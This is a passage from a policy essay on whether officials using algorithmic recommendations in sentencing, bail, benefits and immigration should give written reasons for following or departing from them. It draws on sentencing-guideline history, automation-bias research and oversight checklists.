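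Even a detailed and sincere reason may not be what led to the decision. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had. They were not lying, so asking officials to be honest would not solve the problem. Judge Horne may have been as sincere when he said he would have given Eric Loomis the same sentence without the COMPAS score.

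Researchers can still test the reasons that officials give as a group. Suppose 200 officials review the same claim, and the system recommends an investigation to 100 of them, chosen at random. If 70 of those 100 investigate, compared with 40 of the others, about 30 of the 70 investigated because of the recommendation. If almost all of the 70 cite only facts from the file, many of them have left out the recommendation's influence, although nobody can tell which ones.

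A reason written after a decision can still be useful if it names a fact that somebody else can check, which "It's reasonable" does not. If an official writes that the claimant's March bank statement shows an undeclared salary, a supervisor or court can check the statement, whether or not the official read it before deciding.

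## Proposals: reasons for departure, for deference, or for both

Reformers have proposed requiring written reasons from officials who reject a system's recommendation, from those who follow it, from both, or from the agency that chose the system. Only the duty to justify rejection has a long record that researchers have measured. For seventeen years, American federal judges needed special grounds to depart from a calculated sentencing range, until the Supreme Court made departing much easier.

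### Recommendations as presumptions

The case for requiring officials to justify departures is strongest where they ignore good advice and some ignore it far more than others. In 2020, the law professor Brandon Garrett and the psychologist John Monahan reported this pattern in Virginia, where a scoring tool identifies people convicted of drug and property crimes whose risk of reoffending is low enough for an alternative to prison. In 2016, only 42% of those rated low-risk received an alternative, and the rate varied widely from judge to judge. Some judges paid the tool very little attention, and one likened using it to going to a psychic. Yet most judges who answered a survey agreed that risk should matter at sentencing.

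Two people with the same record and score could go to prison or home depending on the judge. Garrett and Monahan discuss making the recommendation a presumption. A judge who disregarded a low-risk rating would have to state a cogent reason on the record, and a sentencing commission could review these reasons periodically. All judges would then start from the same prediction, which is on average more reliable than their own, but they could still impose prison if they had good grounds.

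The state could also use the reasons to learn what to fix. Garrett and Monahan suggest a menu of common reasons, including the lack of a suitable community program in the area. Most judges in their survey said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison. If judges in one county keep choosing that reason, the state should probably fund a program there, since pressing them to follow the tool would achieve little.

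This presumption would require judges to give reasons only for departures toward harsher sentences, as Kentucky's bail law did. Garrett and Monahan treat Kentucky as a warning because judges who disliked a recommendation could dismiss it in a few words.

### Federal sentencing before and after Booker

The federal sentencing guidelines, in force since 1987, are a worksheet that produces a recommendation much as a risk tool does. A robbery starts at level 20. A death threat adds 2 levels and a prompt guilty plea usually removes 3, which leaves 19. A table converts level 19 into a range of 30 to 37 months for someone with little or no criminal record.

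Until 2005, a judge who wanted to give this defendant 20 months had to identify a circumstance that the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, had not adequately considered. She could not depart from the range simply because she thought it too harsh. She had to state her specific reason, and an appeals court could reverse the sentence if that reason was not permitted. In 2003 Congress required these reasons in writing and told appeals courts to decide for themselves whether the facts justified a departure. A judge who chose 33 months had only to give her general reasons in court, unless the range was more than two years wide, in which case she also had to explain why she chose that point in it.

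In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and give written reasons for a sentence outside it, but those reasons no longer have to fit narrow grounds. Since *Gall v. United States* in 2007, appeals courts have also deferred to the judge, though a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one. *Booker* is therefore evidence about lowering the standard for reasons, but not about removing the requirement to give them.

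Judges used their new freedom to depart from the guideline range, and the share of sentences within it fell from about 72% shortly before Booker to just under 50% a decade later. Prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences, so judges did not cause all of this fall.

The burden had made judges' sentences more alike. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% before the guidelines to 11% in their early years. Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges roughly doubled once the guidelines became advisory. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added about three months to a sentence before Booker and about six after the 2007 decisions. Ryan Scott (2010) found that some judges in Boston went below the guideline range about as often as before, while others did so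 three or four times as often.

Studies of racial gaps in sentencing disagree. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2012 that Black men received sentences 5.5% longer than those of similar white men in 2003 and 2004, when departures were hardest to justify. The gap was 15.2% after *Booker* and 19.5% after *Gall*. In a 2015 study, Yang also found that *Booker* widened the gap between Black and white defendants by nearly two months, or about 4% of the average sentence.

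The choice of baseline matters, because the Commission's own figure for the years before 2003 was 11.2%. Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer (2011) had already criticised the baseline in an earlier version of its analysis. They found that much of the increase came from differences in who went to prison at all, and that the gap in the length of prison terms had changed less.

Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) objected that the Commission compares defendants with similar guideline ranges, even though the range depends partly on what prosecutors charge. Suppose a Black man and a white man commit the same armed robbery, and the prosecutor brings up the gun only against the Black man. His range is higher, so the comparison makes his longer sentence look justified. Starr and Rehavi instead compared people arrested for similar conduct, and they focused on the months around the Booker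 decision so that longer trends wouldn't affect the results. They found no evidence that Booker had widened the racial gap, and traced much of the gap to prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

There is much better evidence that a heavy burden on departures makes judges more consistent than that it reduces racial gaps. Consistency also does little good when the recommendation is bad. For years the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. Judges who followed the guidelines applied that ratio to everyone. The Supreme Court did not confirm until 2007 that a judge could depart from the guidelines simply because she thought the ratio produced excessive sentences.

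### Reasons for relying on a system

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, proposed the opposite duty for officers who hear challenges from people denied government benefits. Officers would have to explain in detail their reliance on an automated decision and identify the computer-generated facts or legal findings they relied on. The hearing is a claimant's chance to show that the computer was wrong, and it is of little use if the officer assumes that computers are right.

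Citron's main example, Colorado's benefits software, shows why this might work. The software applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, that the law did not set for them. An officer who had to name the legal rule behind a refusal would have looked for the limit and found none, while one who had to give reasons only for reversing the computer could have upheld the refusal without looking. Since the software applied the same limits to every such patient, one officer's discovery could have helped all of them.

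Citron also wanted officers to receive training on automation bias, and systems to keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision so that officers could see the findings they had to explain. Citron cites research in which operators showed less bias when they had to explain how far they had relied on automation. Citron compares the duty to explain to a judge's warning to a jury about doubtful evidence, which is a milder step than excluding the evidence.

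The proposal applies only to people who ask for a hearing. It also works better for software that applies legal rules than for software that estimates risks. An officer can look up an income limit, but she cannot look up whether an estimated 70% chance of undeclared income should have been 40%. She could still say which facts in the file support the estimate.

Nevada planned a tool with the opposite incentive, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). It would draft rulings on contested unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and documents. A referee who agreed with a draft would sign and issue it, but if she disagreed, she would have to revise it and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Investigators might well find a fault in the tool, but a referee can't know beforehand whether they will find fault with her instead.

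### Making the agency justify the system

Both proposals assume that officials can judge a system's output if they have the right incentives. Green (2022) doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court cases on human oversight. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

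Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask of them. People follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Explaining an algorithm's output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also found that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, and when critics point to errors, it can answer that the staff are there to catch them.

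On this view, a rule about who fills in the form comes too late, so Green would put the burden on the agency before it starts using the system. First, the agency must show in a written report that the algorithm is acceptable at all, that it is accurate enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on human discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also show by experiment that they can, starting with inexpensive tests on the public and then testing the staff who will use it. Second, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

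Under this rule, the Home Office could not have justified using IPIC on the grounds that officials can reject its recommendations. It would have had to show by experiment, before using the tool, that officials do reject the bad ones. Without that evidence, the default would be not to use it.

That default is demanding, and Green's pessimism about reviewers may be too general. Green wrote before the study of default judgments, in which assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. But the proposal doesn't depend on that pessimism, because an agency whose reviewers do well can run the experiment and show that they do.

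Public approval is a weaker test, because the public can reject a good system. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to pressure from residents and dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Calibration ordinarily means that when a system gives an event a 70% chance, it happens about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated prediction can still support a bad recommendation, though, and a court that checked only whether the 70% was accurate would not consider whether a 70% chance justified an investigation.

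Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

### Reasons for both choices

Judges in Virginia could follow or reject the recommendation of a tool for low-risk offenders without giving a reason. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Jérémie Lumbroso explains that judges had to justify sentences outside the state's guidelines, but the tool's recommendation widened the permitted range, so prison and the alternative both counted as compliance. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appeared only in the statistics because nobody had asked judges for reasons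 in individual cases. Lumbroso accepts that the study doesn't show whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap.

Lumbroso wants reasons both for the recommendation and for whatever the person then does with it. Each should include what would have made the choice go the other way. The housing official might write that she would not have opened an investigation if the claimant had declared the salary on his March bank statement. A colleague can check the bank statement. The agency can also test the stated condition by changing the relevant fact and seeing whether the decision changes. The proposal is mainly for AI agents, which can run the same case again. An official would remember the claimant, so her agency would need to test her with a similar invented file.

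Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reaches a similar rule by a different argument. Buijsman holds that a person should be able to explain the final decision without referring to an AI whose workings nobody understands. "The system recommended it" would then never count as a reason for either choice. Buijsman would also avoid having people merely check outputs, because they do it badly. In one experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort.

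Buijsman's rule is harder to defend when a system is useful because it finds what people can't. If an AI detects a disease from a pattern no doctor can see, a doctor who must give independent grounds for acting on the finding has to ignore it or order another test. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long used treatments nobody could explain, and that insisting on explanations can leave patients undiagnosed. The rule is easier to defend for benefits and bail, where a person can usually read the relevant facts.

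### Samples and flagged cases

Agencies may not need to give reasons for every decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits for excessive agreement with AI and would reserve affirmative reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. It also suggests that AI could flag cases that need closer review and detect inconsistent decisions in similar cases.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has turned similar ideas into a self-assessment tool, which is not a test of legal compliance. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes recording and analysing every override. That step alone would repeat the asymmetry of the Home Office's form, but the checklist also includes sampling decision logs, for example 10% of the total, with both positive and negative outcomes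 in the sample. Other items are planted errors, a maximum workload per shift, and regular tests of how staff decide without the system.

National authorities give more general guidance. Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, recommends in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A form that requires reasons can provide evidence of diligence, but it can't give a reviewer the capacity to check the output. France's authority, CNIL, makes that point in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), warning that human review works only if the reviewer can fully assess the output.

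If reviewers see or explain only flagged cases, what triggers a flag affects which errors they can catch. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. A system that flags cases where its own confidence is low will miss those where it is confidently wrong. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, avoids this by making the reviewer finish her own assessment before she sees the AI's, then showing the two side by side with the differences highlighted. An agency could require a reason whenever the two differ, whether the reviewer then keeps her view or adopts the AI's. This would still miss cases where both make the same mistake, so the agency would also need to check random samples.

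Auditors also need to know which outputs were wrong, and that can be in dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a system's supplier, its user and the courts may disagree about what is fair.

### Boilerplate

Any duty to give reasons invites stock phrases. Kentucky's judges used "flight risk", and the students who accepted bad suggestions used "worth adding". Even people who ask for something more specific may not get it. Lumbroso audited ten records from projects that required people to state what would make them reverse each decision. All ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead.

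Decision-makers keep using stock phrases when doing so has no consequences. In a 1980 case that Lumbroso cites, New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the trial judge had not explained how he estimated the sum he awarded. It held that "naked conclusions" do not satisfy the duty to give findings. An agency could similarly refuse to act on an investigation until the official had named a document that supported it. ICE's worksheets provided no such check, because detention continued however poor the reasons were.

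Garrett and Monahan doubt that even individual reasons are enough. They discuss Harris County, Texas, where a federal court found that judges imposed money bail almost automatically on people who could not pay. Judges required to give specific reasons could keep doing this and just write longer explanations. The agency or court therefore has to compare decisions as well as read reasons. It can at least use repeated wording to choose which files to read, since a sentence that appears in 200 of 300 explanations probably contains little about any of those cases.

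### The time cost

An official with sixty claims to decide would need five hours to spend five minutes writing reasons for each. In the Harris County case, a federal appeals court thought that requiring written reasons for every bail decision would burden the judges too much.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 recommendations a week, 50 of them wrong, and officials reject 60. Each written reason takes five minutes. Suppose also that 200 of the recommendations are to investigate someone, and that these include 30 of the 50 wrong ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

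| Rule | Cases a week | Staff time a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for departure only | 60 | 5 hours |
| Reasons for deference only | 940 | 78 hours |
| Reasons for both | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| Reasons for both, only when the system recommends investigating | 200 | 17 hours |
| No reasons, but a supervisor rechecks 10% of agreements for 20 minutes each | 94 | 31 hours |

If reasons worked as well as they did for the students, requiring them for every choice would prevent 12 errors a week and take about seven hours of staff time per error prevented. Requiring them only for recommended investigations would prevent about seven errors a week, at a little over two hours each. The narrower rule takes less staff time per error because, in the example, most errors are among the recommended investigations. A real office would need an audit to find out whether that was true of its own errors.

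Rechecking a sample prevents few errors directly. If officials accept 33 wrong recommendations a week, the supervisor will see about three of them. Over three months that adds up to roughly 40, which may be enough to show what kinds of recommendation the system gets wrong.

Giving reasons also takes little time compared with what a system saves. AUSPUBLAW reports that Nevada planned to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spent another fifteen minutes writing down why she agreed with the system would still save more than two and a half hours, so an agency that says it can't spare the fifteen minutes is really objecting to review.

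### More bad departures

The best argument against requiring reasons for deference is that it will lead some officials to reject good advice. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, nine in ten bail judges already did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and they were no more accurate overall than people without it.

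A reviewer needs strong evidence to justify departing from a system that is usually right. Suppose 5% of its recommendations are wrong, and wrongly following one is as bad as wrongly departing from one. Departing is then worthwhile only when the system is more likely wrong than right. The odds start at 19 to 1 in its favour, so the reviewer needs evidence that is more than 19 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. An expired appeal deadline that the system overlooked may meet this standard, but a vague feeling that the recommendation is wrong almost certainly doesn't.

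The standard for departing from a recommendation is lower when wrongly following it does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. If a mistaken investigation is three times as bad as a missed one, the reviewer should reject a recommendation to investigate once she puts the chance that it is wrong above 25%. Evidence about six times as common when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right is then enough. Requiring reasons for deference therefore makes more sense when a system recommends detaining people or stopping their benefits than when it recommends releasing or paying them.

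Requiring reasons for both following and departing from a system's output avoids rewarding departure for its own sake. The students who had to explain every choice rejected more bad suggestions without rejecting more good ones, although half of the suggestions they received were bad. Green wants researchers to test another approach, used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there screen reports of child neglect with a risk tool, and overriding it requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval. One evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught more with less paperwork.

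### Blame

Under Citron's rule, an officer who upholds a wrong refusal leaves a signed account of why she trusted the computer, which ties the mistake to her. If her agency gave her ten minutes and an incomplete file, the account will make her look careless without showing the agency's part in the mistake.

Green describes what happened after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. Detroit's police chief said on television that facial recognition had not failed and that the investigation had been horrible. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But its leaders had chosen to use the software, which the chief had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated better, but puts the larger responsibility on the people who adopted the system.

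Green's answer is the agency's published report, which would shift attention from the official to the leaders who chose the system and the companies that supplied it. The EDPS checklist adds a systemic review of root causes after each failure, instead of scapegoating. Neither proposal would stop an agency from disciplining an official, but both would make it harder to claim that she was the only cause of a failure.

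The form could help if it had a space for the official to record what she could not check. If bank records were missing from 300 files and officials had noted this on the form each time, the agency would have trouble blaming the official whose case went wrong.
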